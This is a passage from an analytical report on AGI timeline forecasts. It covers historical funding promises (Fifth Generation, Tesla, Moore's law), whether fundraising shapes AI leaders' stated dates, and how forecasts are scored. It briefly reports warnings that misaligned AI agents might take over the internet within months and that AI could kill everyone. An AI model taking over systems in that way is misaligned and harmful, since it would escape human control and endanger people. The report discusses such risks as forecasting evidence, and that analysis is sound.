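Japan's promise led to even more spending abroad. In 1983, the British government responded with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million, of which industry was to pay £150 million. Britain returned to funding AI ten years after Lighthill's report, partly out of fear of Japanese machines that had not yet been built. According to Michie, the officials in charge carefully avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and called the work "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". The US defence research agency DARPA used the Japanese plan to argue for its own Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about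 $1 billion over the following decade.

The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel assessed the results in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (June 1992). He credited the engineers with large gains from parallel computing and with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. He estimated that the economic impact so far was "probably close to zero" and wrote that an economist would have to call the project a total failure at that point. But he considered this the wrong standard for basic research and thought the long-run impact would probably be enormous. He thought the public had mistaken a broad vision for the project's final targets.

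*Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) similarly argues that the ministry's main aim was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. This defence is fair to the engineers, who did build the parallel machines. But when a project has both a broad vision and narrow targets, its promoters can use the vision to attract attention and later claim success because the targets were met. Funders can guard against this by writing down at the outset whether they are paying for the vision or the targets.

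Although the project failed to reach the vision, the ministry funded it for the full ten years and added another year of work, to March 1993. A smaller follow-on project ran until March 1995. In 1992, the ministry also started a new ten-year programme, Real World Computing. Unlike the British council, the ministry had designed and publicised the project itself, so cancelling it early would have meant admitting its own mistake.

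### Self-driving cars

In October 2016, Tesla announced that all the cars it was making had the hardware needed to drive themselves. Buyers could pay $3,000 in advance for "Full Self-Driving Capability", on top of $5,000 for a driver-assistance package. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. In April 2019, he told investors he felt "very confident" about driverless Tesla taxis in 2020 and expected more than a million of them on the road. Within weeks, Tesla raised about $2.7 billion from new shares and convertible debt.

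Tesla had no driverless taxis in 2020, but it still raised about $12 billion that year by selling shares. Its market value rose from about $45 billion at the time of the 2019 claim to more than $1 trillion in October 2021. Its car sales were also growing quickly, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the promise of self-driving. But missing the date did not stop Tesla from raising money. When it opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the passenger seat of each car to monitor it.

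In February 2023, a group of shareholders sued Tesla and Musk, claiming that they had misled investors for four years about how well and how safely the technology worked and how soon it would be ready. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in September 2024. She ruled that statements about plans and timing were forward-looking and therefore protected, and that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that the rest were knowingly false.

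An earlier case about car production, *Wochos v. Tesla*, shows why such suits usually fail. In 2017, Tesla said it was on track to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. It made about 2,400 in the entire fourth quarter. Shareholders sued, claiming that Tesla's managers had known the company could not meet the goal, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit in January 2021. The court treated both the goal and the words "on track" as forward-looking, and held that Tesla had given enough warnings to qualify for the safe harbour. To win, the shareholders would have needed a false statement about the present, such as a claim that Tesla had finished a production line when it had not.

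Tesla's customers are in a stronger position because they paid for a product. At the end of 2024, the company reported $3.6 billion of deferred revenue from car sales, money it had received for features and services it still had to provide, including self-driving. In January 2025, Musk admitted that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought the self-driving option. That August, a federal judge allowed many of the buyers in California to sue as a group.

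In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a ten-year pay plan for Musk that includes a million robotaxis in commercial operation as one of its goals. This fits van Lente's description of a promise that turns into a requirement, although the requirement came six years after the promise and gave Musk until 2035.

In May 2018, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors. It would pay $900 million at once and the other $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. General Motors had told investors to expect a taxi service in 2019. Cruise missed that date, so SoftBank did not make the second payment. Microsoft, General Motors and other investors still put in more than $2 billion in January 2021. In March 2022, General Motors bought out SoftBank's stake and invested the $1.35 billion that SoftBank had not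 paid.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed the time and money needed to expand the service and an increasingly competitive market. California had also suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street. Missing the 2019 date had delayed one payment, but General Motors kept funding the service for another five years.

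### Moore's law

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling about every year. He predicted that the doubling would continue for a decade, raising the number from about 60 to about 65,000. In 1975, he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years.

Moore had extended a trend, and the chip industry later turned it into a schedule. American chip makers published a joint roadmap in the early 1990s, and an international version followed from the late 1990s until 2016. The roadmap listed how small a chip's features should be in each future year, the materials and machines this would require, and the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 2.05 years.

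A shared date is useful because a chip factory needs new machines, chemicals and design software at the same time. Suppose a chip maker and a machine maker must each invest $1 billion. Each gets back $1.5 billion if both are ready on time, and nothing if the other is late. Investing is worthwhile when the chance p that the other company will be ready satisfies

1.5p > 1

so p has to be more than two thirds. If each company puts the chance at 50%, neither invests and the new chip does not appear. If a published roadmap raises their estimates to 80%, both invest and the chip arrives on schedule, although the technology is the same in both cases.

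Economists and sociologists call this a self-fulfilling forecast, and Moore later described his law that way. Sarma and colleagues list among the limitations of AGI forecasting that forecasts shape what they predict. A widely shared AGI date could similarly bring forward spending on chips and power stations.

Shared expectations can only solve coordination problems. Chip makers usually knew roughly how to build the next generation or two, and sales of each generation paid for the one after. The engineers on the Fifth Generation project also had a schedule, steady funding and industrial partners, but nobody knew how to make a computer hold a conversation. If developers mainly need more computing power, an AGI date is more likely to be self-fulfilling than if they still need several discoveries.

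Intel eventually could not keep to the schedule. It had planned to sell chips made with its 10-nanometre process in about 2016, but did not ship them in large numbers until 2019. When it announced in July 2020 that the following generation would also be late, its shares fell 16% in a day. TSMC, a rival manufacturer in Taiwan, was meeting its own dates, so designers who needed the most advanced chips could have them made there instead.

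### When a missed date costs money

Funding followed promises in the cases of British AI, the Fifth Generation, Tesla, Cruise and the chip industry, but no particular grant can be traced to Simon and Newell's speech. The theory fits the evidence on deadlines less well. SoftBank and the chip makers tied money to specific milestones, but the British council had never told AI researchers what they had to achieve by 1973, so Lighthill could judge them against the most optimistic claims anyone in the field had made.

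Missing a date lost developers money when their funders or customers could easily leave. The British council could refuse the next application, and a chip designer could move its orders to TSMC. SoftBank had reserved the right to wait. Tesla's shareholders could also sell at any time, but enough investors accepted each new date, and the company's growing car business supported its share price in the meantime.

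These cases can't show how often projects lose funding after missing their dates, because all of the cases are famous. Suppose that 100 projects miss their dates, 80 quietly lose their funding, and the other 20 continue and become well known. A historian who studies only the well-known projects would conclude that missing a date is harmless. Relying on famous cases can also exaggerate the harm, since the severity of the British cuts is what made them famous.

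Today's AI developers also have large revenues, which the early projects lacked. The British laboratories and the Fifth Generation project depended on public money, so one disappointed funder could end the work. At its October 2026 rate of $81 billion a year, Anthropic brings in more than the Fifth Generation project cost in less than two days, before adjusting for inflation. Tesla is the closest match, because it sold working cars while Musk gave dates for when better ones would arrive.

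But Anthropic has also promised its suppliers about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, far more than any of the earlier projects did. The Edinburgh researchers lost their robot project when the British council withdrew its support, but they had not committed to paying for ten more years of computing.

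## Whether funding changes the dates developers state

Many people suspect that the heads of AI companies give early dates for AGI because investors like to hear them. Tesla's investors kept buying its shares while Elon Musk missed one self-driving date after another. AI company leaders mostly expect AGI, or something close to it, by about 2030, whereas the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Gizmodo similarly contrasted Mark Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "in sight" with the slower progress expected by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Funding may explain the gap, but there are at least three other possible causes.

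### Four explanations for early dates

Company leaders say they can see progress that outsiders cannot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Very few people outside the leading companies could have known that at the time.

Another explanation is that people who already expect AGI soon start these companies. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to found a business to build it. If so, the leaders believe the dates they state, but their views are not typical of researchers.

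Sceptics regard the dates as sales talk, and compare them to forecasts of cryptocurrency prices by the head of a cryptocurrency firm. The newsletter writer amrithk claims in *AGI Timelines Are All Over the Map* that Altman's predictions "align perfectly with funding rounds, talent recruiting, and competitive positioning moments". Early dates could also help companies influence governments, which have little reason to hurry if they expect AGI in 2050.

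Finally, the leaders may use a less demanding definition of AGI than the researchers do. Axios noted in early 2025 that the definition varies from company to company.

All four could be true of the same person. But they predict different things:

| Explanation | Heads of laboratories with a rich parent company | Private statements | People who have left | When a leader's date moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
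| Leaders see unreleased systems | Just as early | Same as in public | Early at first, then closer to outsiders' dates | After internal results |
| Optimists found the companies | Just as early | Same as in public | Still early | Seldom |
| Early dates are useful | Later | Later | Later | Before raising money, hiring or lobbying |
| Leaders use an easier definition | Depends on their definition | Same as in public | Early, if they keep the definition | When the definition changes |

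### Definitions and inside knowledge

Differences in definition don't seem to explain the whole gap between the company heads' dates and those of surveyed experts, though nobody has asked the company heads the survey questions. Hassabis requires AGI to have every human cognitive ability, and he still gives even odds by about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, even though its definition is in some ways easier to meet than HLMI. Definitions matter more for Altman, whose end-of-2026 date depends on what OpenAI chooses to call AGI.

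Evidence from 2026 supports the claim of inside knowledge. On 12 September that year, Amodei published his remark about faster progress. METR's later study of Anthropic's internal data supported him and found a larger acceleration than the AI Futures Project's forecasters had thought likely. Amodei therefore knew something that well-informed outsiders did not, and described it roughly correctly.

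However, METR confirmed a rate of progress, not a date for powerful AI. Inside knowledge also tends to put leaders only months ahead, so it can't explain most of a gap of 12 years or more.

### Start-ups and laboratories with a rich parent

OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise money from outside investors, while Google pays for DeepMind. In January 2025, Amodei gave a range centred on about mid-2027, and Hassabis gave one centred on about 2029. Hassabis's stricter definition could account for some of that two-year difference. If the need for outside money explained the whole gap between developers' and researchers' dates, his date should have been close to the researchers' 2042.

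Hassabis has other reasons to give early dates, though. He competes for computing power within Google and recruits from the same small group of researchers as his rivals. He may also want to influence governments. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that he told Axios in May 2026 that AGI was achievable by 2029, with one or two breakthroughs still to come. The site interprets the interview as an admission that he uses the date to pressure policymakers, but one site's reading of one interview is weak evidence of his motives.

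Meta is an even less clean comparison, because it pays for AI from its advertising business but still has to satisfy shareholders. *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company's free cash flow had fallen to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, from $8.55 billion a year earlier. The day before Meta announced this, Zuckerberg argued in The Wall Street Journal that AI might soon deliver "personal superintelligence to everyone". Even if he isn't asking shareholders for more money, he has to explain what they will get for the amount he is spending.

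Some start-up founders also give fairly late dates. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away. He also argued that the field needed new ideas, not only larger training runs, which supports the case for funding a small research company. Founders have an incentive to give dates that suit their business plans, and those aren't always the earliest dates.

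### Who founds and joins these companies

Shane Legg's dates are good evidence that some founders were optimistic about timelines long before they had a financial reason to be. In 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg wrote on his blog that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. He later settled on even odds by 2028, and he still gave that date in 2023. He formed his view before he had a company, so fundraising cannot have caused it, and he barely changed it as DeepMind grew and Google bought the company.

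The same selection affects employees. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 expect AGI within ten years. If 45 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 join a company that is trying to build AGI, half its staff will expect AGI within ten years, compared with a tenth of the field, even though nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind. Surveys that under-represent company staff are biased the other way, toward later dates.

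Investors can also affect which dates the public hears by choosing which founders to fund. Suppose ten founders sincerely give dates from 2028 to 2060, and investors back only the two with the earliest dates. Those two will hire the staff, build the models and give the interviews, so the public will hear their dates, even though funding has not changed what any founder believes or says. This selection makes it hard to separate the effects of optimism and funding, and comparing one leader's statements before and after a funding round would not reveal it.

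### What leaders say in private

If leaders exaggerate for effect, they should sound more cautious when they don't expect the public to hear them. On 2 July 2026, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that AI agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. Reuters heard a recording, according to Aaj TV's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026). He published his enthusiastic newspaper article less than four weeks later.

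The contrast fits the sceptics' view, but both statements could be true, since agents can disappoint for four months while superintelligence remains a few years away. Zuckerberg also had a reason to blame the technology, because he was explaining a reorganisation that had gone badly. He still expected Meta's AI investments to bring larger benefits within three to six months.

The recording also suggests that Meta's earlier optimism was genuine. Zuckerberg said that when executives planned the reorganisation in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. In May, the company laid off about 10% of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams. The layoffs helped pay for computing infrastructure, so they are only partial evidence of that optimism, but a company that was only pretending to expect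 rapid progress is unlikely to have reorganised itself around it.

Emails made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its founders took AGI seriously long before they had anything to sell. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build it. In September 2017, Sutskever warned Musk that the terms he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI, a concern that suggests Sutskever didn't see AGI as just a marketing term. But Musk was a potential donor in 2015 and an actual one in 2017, so Altman and Sutskever also had financial motives. Neither email gives a date for AGI to compare with later public statements.

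Financial projections are another kind of private statement. In 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI projected revenue of about $100 billion for 2029. A few months later Altman, its chief executive, reportedly told President-elect Trump that the industry would deliver AGI before the end of his term, in January 2029. The projected revenue would pay a million workers $100,000 each for a year, which is a small sum for a technology that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore gave its investors a more sober picture than Altman reportedly gave Trump. It may have expected competitors to push prices down, or thought that investors would not believe a higher figure.

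Anthropic's March 2025 forecast also varied between documents. In the public announcement of its submission to the US government, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission itself, it said only that such systems could emerge "as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Officials received the weaker wording, which suggests that Anthropic did not sharpen the date to influence them. A more ordinary explanation for the difference is that someone shortened the sentence for the web page.

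Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound measured in the press but talk about their fears in private. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava quotes him in *Átveheti az internet feletti hatalmat az AI akár 6-12 hónapon belül*. He was describing fears about AI's dangers, but someone who fears a catastrophe by 2030 must also expect very capable AI by then.

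### People who left

Former employees can discuss AGI without worrying about their employer's next funding round. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later changed its policy and let him keep them. A year later he led the work on *AI 2027*, whose dates were at least as early as those of most company heads. He now runs a forecasting organisation that became famous for an early date, so he still has a reputation at stake. But during 2025 he moved his median forecast to a later date, which someone who mainly wanted attention would have been reluctant to do.

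Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity vested, according to NDTV. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, agreed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% in the next decade. The two described similar beliefs even though only Coxon gave up money, but Hubinger allowed more time.

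Kokotajlo and Coxon kept their early dates after they no longer owned a share of their companies, which suggests that such dates are not only a way to raise a company's value. However, the departures that make news are unrepresentative, because a researcher who resigns because AI might kill everyone by 2030 is probably more likely to say so publicly than one who leaves because AGI looks fifty years away. Better evidence would come from asking everyone who left a company in a given year when they expect AGI, and comparing their answers with those of people who stayed.

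### Warnings before the share offerings

Early dates could help companies sell shares, but warnings of disaster would less obviously attract investors. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) pointed out in June that the two companies had spent a fortnight warning that AI was advancing too fast for regulators. In the same period, both had released their most powerful models and filed confidentially to sell shares. Anthropic wrote that AI able to build its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Altman called for an international body that could slow development when necessary, according to Semafor.

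On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The letter, as reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

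The letter would be stronger evidence if the staff had written it independently. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Signing was therefore unlikely to anger those two employers. A copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 people who signed by the end of the first day did so anonymously. They gained no personal publicity, which suggests that they meant what they signed. But the signatories asked for the ability to slow everyone at once, which would not require any company to give up its lead.

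Amodei's September essay was riskier for Anthropic because the company was about to list its shares. In it, he called for slower improvement in AI models and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Shares in AI-related companies fell the following Monday. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the banks handling the offering might lower the valuation or postpone the sale. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" and accused him of being alarmist before the offering (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

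Altman risked less when he said in the same week that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", because OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready to do so before 2027.

### Whether warnings are advertisements

Critics reply that a warning about a dangerous product also advertises how powerful it is. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and argues that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already at it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more willing to accept that Amodei is worried, but notes that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports readings that range from a marketing ploy before the share offering to a proposal that does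 far too little.

The essays give the critics some support. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to learn much from. That is a reasonable technical argument, but Anthropic was far behind OpenAI in 2023, and a slowdown would have helped to keep it there. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes responded similarly, so concern about safety can be good for business even when it is sincere.

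Investors could read the September essay as no threat to profits. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, pointed out that the companies were not offering to cancel their share sales, stop buying computing power or stop training models. In November, Anthropic sold its shares for more than the planned price range. The warnings didn't ruin the offering, but it's impossible to tell from the price whether they helped, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing very quickly.

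If critics treat every boast and every warning as advertising, no statement could be evidence against their view. They need to say what a company would not do if it were only advertising. Plausibly, such a company would not keep warning once it had the money, and would not delay its own products.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of about six weeks. By then the company's market value had fallen from about $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so it was an awkward time to announce product delays.

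A six-week delay could leave Anthropic's annualised revenue about $14 billion lower than it would otherwise have been. This estimate assumes that annualised revenue keeps rising by $10 billion a month, as it did in October, and that all the growth depends on new models. The true cost is probably smaller, because existing models can also attract new customers, but few companies would pay even a quarter of that for the publicity from an essay.

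A critic can still point out that Anthropic sold its shares before announcing the delay. thezvi, who has followed the company closely, judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. The November decision makes it hard to believe that the warnings were only for investors. It is weaker evidence about the dates themselves, because an early date makes a warning more urgent. Amodei might sincerely want a slowdown and still prefer to say "6 to 12 months" rather than "perhaps within five years".

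### What companies disclose before selling shares

Finance researchers have studied whether companies in other industries talk up their prospects before selling shares. Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, looked at listed companies that were about to sell more shares. Starting six months before the offering, the companies disclosed far more, particularly in the categories where they had the most choice. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were also selling.

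Lang and Lundholm then used share prices to tell useful information from hype. A company's share price should rise and stay up if it tells investors something true and important, but fall back later if it merely excites them. Share prices of companies that greatly increased their disclosures rose before the offering, then dropped sharply when it was announced and kept underperforming afterwards. Prices fell only slightly for companies that had disclosed at a steady rate. This suggests that some of the extra publicity was hype, and that it helped the companies raise money more cheaply.

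However, the companies did not make more statements about the future, the category that includes AGI dates. Securities law at the time strongly discouraged such statements before an offering. The sample was also small, with 41 industrial companies in 1992.

The Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed those rules in 2005, and Shroff, Sun and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment in *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (2013). They compared companies' disclosures in the 90 days before filing for an offering with the same companies' disclosures at other times, and with those of similar companies that weren't selling shares. After the change, companies issued about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases in those 90 days. Good news made up a disproportionate share of the increase.

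Yet Shroff and colleagues found no sign that share prices fell back after the good news, as they would have if it had been hype. They warn that their test for this has limited statistical power. The gap between the prices at which traders bought and sold also narrowed, which suggests that investors were better informed. The researchers cite evidence that hype before offerings was common until Congress tightened corporate reporting rules in 2002, and then disappeared.

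These results make it plausible that AI companies say more, and sound more optimistic, when they are about to raise money, but they don't show that the extra optimism is false. AI start-ups raise much of their money privately, from a few large investors who can inspect their accounts and try their models. Those investors need interviews less than small retail investors do. Job applicants who want to know whether a company is close to AGI may depend far more on public statements.

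### How to study AGI dates and funding rounds

No published study appears to compare the dates of AI leaders' statements with the dates of their companies' funding rounds. amrithk claims that Altman's predictions coincide with funding rounds but gives no data. When a company raises money often, some predictions will fall near a round by chance. If a company closes two rounds a year and any prediction within 60 days before or after a round counts as a match, up to 240 days of the year qualify, so up to about two thirds of randomly timed predictions would match.

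The harder problem is that new models can cause both the predictions and the funding. A successful model makes the leader more optimistic and investors keener at the same time. Three well-known statements show how closely these events can follow one another:

| New model | Statement | Funding round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, 23 September 2024 | $6.6 billion, 2 October 2024 |
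| OpenAI's o3, 20 December 2024 | Altman's claim to know how to build AGI, early January 2025 | $40 billion, 31 March 2025 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI, 6 March 2025 | $3.5 billion, 3 March 2025 |

An invented example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose leaders say AGI is three years away just after a new model comes out and four years away at other times, and funding has no effect on what they say. New models also attract investment, so 16 of 20 "three years" statements fall close to a funding round, but only 4 of 20 "four years" statements do. The average is (16 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 20 = 3.2 years near a round and (4 × 3 + 16 × 4) / 20 = 3.8 years away from one. Funding seems to shorten the stated timelines by about seven months, but the new models caused the entire difference.

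A proper study would collect every dated prediction by the heads of the main companies since about 2022. People who did not know when the funding rounds took place would record the event each leader was predicting, the probability and the number of years away. The researchers could then estimate

Y = a + bF + cM + e

where Y is the number of years until AGI in a statement, and a is a separate starting level for each speaker. F is 1 if the company was raising money at the time and 0 otherwise, M measures how good its best internal model was, and e is everything else. If fundraising makes the stated dates earlier, b will be negative. The dates need care, because negotiations start months before a company announces a round, and leaders see a model long before customers do. Companies would have to supply some of this information, or a court would have to make it public.

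Hassabis's forecasts could serve as a partial control. If Amodei's predicted wait for AGI shortened by a year during a funding round while Hassabis's shortened by six months, general progress in AI might explain six months of Amodei's change, and the other six could be due to fundraising.

Such a study could detect only large effects. Six leaders who each raised two funding rounds a year would provide 48 rounds in four years. If a leader's answers vary by about two years from one statement to the next for unrelated reasons, comparing 48 statements made near a round with 48 others gives a standard error of 2 × √(2/48), or about 0.4 years. Fundraising would have to shift the dates by roughly a year for the study to detect it reliably.

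They would also miss constant exaggeration. OpenAI and Anthropic have been raising money, or preparing to, for most of the past few years. A chief executive who always gave a date five years earlier than his honest estimate would do so both near a funding round and away from one, so b would be zero.

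## How dated claims are scored afterwards

Comparing a chief executive's forecasts across funding rounds would not reveal that they were always five years too early, but anyone could see that a forecast was wrong once its date passed without AGI. Many claims are too vague to check, however, and most of the important dates are still in the future. Meanwhile, forecasters can learn something from the years that have already passed without AGI, and from predictions about the steps that lead to it.

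### What a scorer needs

A scorer needs a fixed target, a date, a probability and someone to judge the result. Metaculus defines the target in its written resolution criteria, and OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to use an expert panel as the judge. Most public statements by company leaders include at most a date.

Targets can turn out to be vague even when the forecaster tried to be precise. In January 2026, a blogger predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). After a run of news about AI proving theorems, he decided the prediction had failed, but when he looked more closely, the result was more ambiguous than he had thought. A prediction like this leaves open, for example, how much human mathematicians may help.

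The probability is the part of a dated claim that people most often leave out. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its team grades them in the following edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the team counted 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Few forecasters are this open about their record, but 48% is hard to interpret without probabilities. It would be excellent if most of the events had seemed very unlikely and poor if most had seemed nearly certain. The deadline also affects the score, because an event that happens in the thirteenth month counts as a miss.

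### The Brier score

The most common way to score probabilities comes from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For N forecasts, the score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

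Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and forecaster B gives it 10%. If AGI does not arrive by then, A scores 0.6² = 0.36 and B scores 0.1² = 0.01. If it does, A scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and B scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance but says 100%, to sound confident, expects to score 0 seven times in ten and 1 three times in ten, an average of 0.30. If they say 70%, the average is lower, and so better, at 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

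One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If 60% was the best estimate anyone could have made, B would still beat A four times out of ten. Over many forecasts, a scorer can also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. This is difficult for AGI because its first arrival is a single event. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

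A Brier score for a single date can also reveal little about how good a forecaster's view was. Demis Hassabis gives AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade, so his forecast will score about 0.25 whether or not it arrives by then. To judge his view, a scorer would also need his probabilities for earlier and later years.

Early scores favour people who are good at short-term questions. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI models and people predict events, now uses a version of the Brier score rescaled to 0–100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that most of those had short deadlines.

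### Scoring before the final date

Forecasters can compare their views before AGI arrives if they give probabilities for several years. Each year without AGI is then evidence, and its strength depends on how likely each of them thought that outcome was.

Suppose forecaster A gave a 40% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026, and forecaster B gave a 90% chance. If it doesn't arrive, the result favours B by 0.9 to 0.4, a factor of 2.25. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then give B's view a weight of about 69% and A's 31%. Someone who had thought A three times as likely to be right should still favour A, by 3 to 2.25. One such result is modest evidence, and it would take four independent results of the same strength to favour B by about 25 to 1.

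The arrival of AGI would be stronger evidence. A gave it six times the probability that B did, so it would favour A by a factor of 6.

The table extends the example with invented probabilities for other years.

| By the end of | A's chance of AGI | B's chance of AGI | Factor in favour of B if AGI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30% | 5% | 1.4 |
| 2026 | 60% | 10% | 2.25 |
| 2028 | 80% | 18% | 4.1 |
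| 2030 | 90% | 25% | 7.5 |

Each factor already includes the earlier ones, so multiplying them would be a mistake. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the total evidence for B is 7.5 to 1.

A's median date would also move without A changing their mind. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, A has 40 percentage points of probability left for later years or never, 20 of which fall in 2027 and 2028. The chance of AGI in those two years is then 20/40 = 50%, so A's median moves from some time in 2026 to the end of 2028. A forecaster whose date keeps slipping may therefore be consistent.

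One complaint about AGI forecasts is that AGI is always a few years away. Axios pointed out in early 2025 that technology leaders were making the same predictions as two years before, when ChatGPT came out. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Their median date will always be about three years ahead. Two years without AGI would count little against the forecast, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 64% chance (0.8²). Ten years without it would count seriously against the forecast, because they gave that only an 11% chance.

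The same arithmetic shows that outcomes so far provide little evidence about the accuracy of surveys of AI researchers. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, but that outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under a sceptic's forecast of 1% as under theirs.

### Ninety-five old predictions

Old predictions have had more time to fail. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had found them by searching the literature back to 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

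Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he took the middle, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he took the median. Some people gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, and he used those dates unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century".

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. They were most commonly 16 to 25 years away when the prediction was made, as in 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed a similar pattern. A common explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their current career.

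Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed, since only 12 of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy could be estimated chose a date within five years of their expected death.

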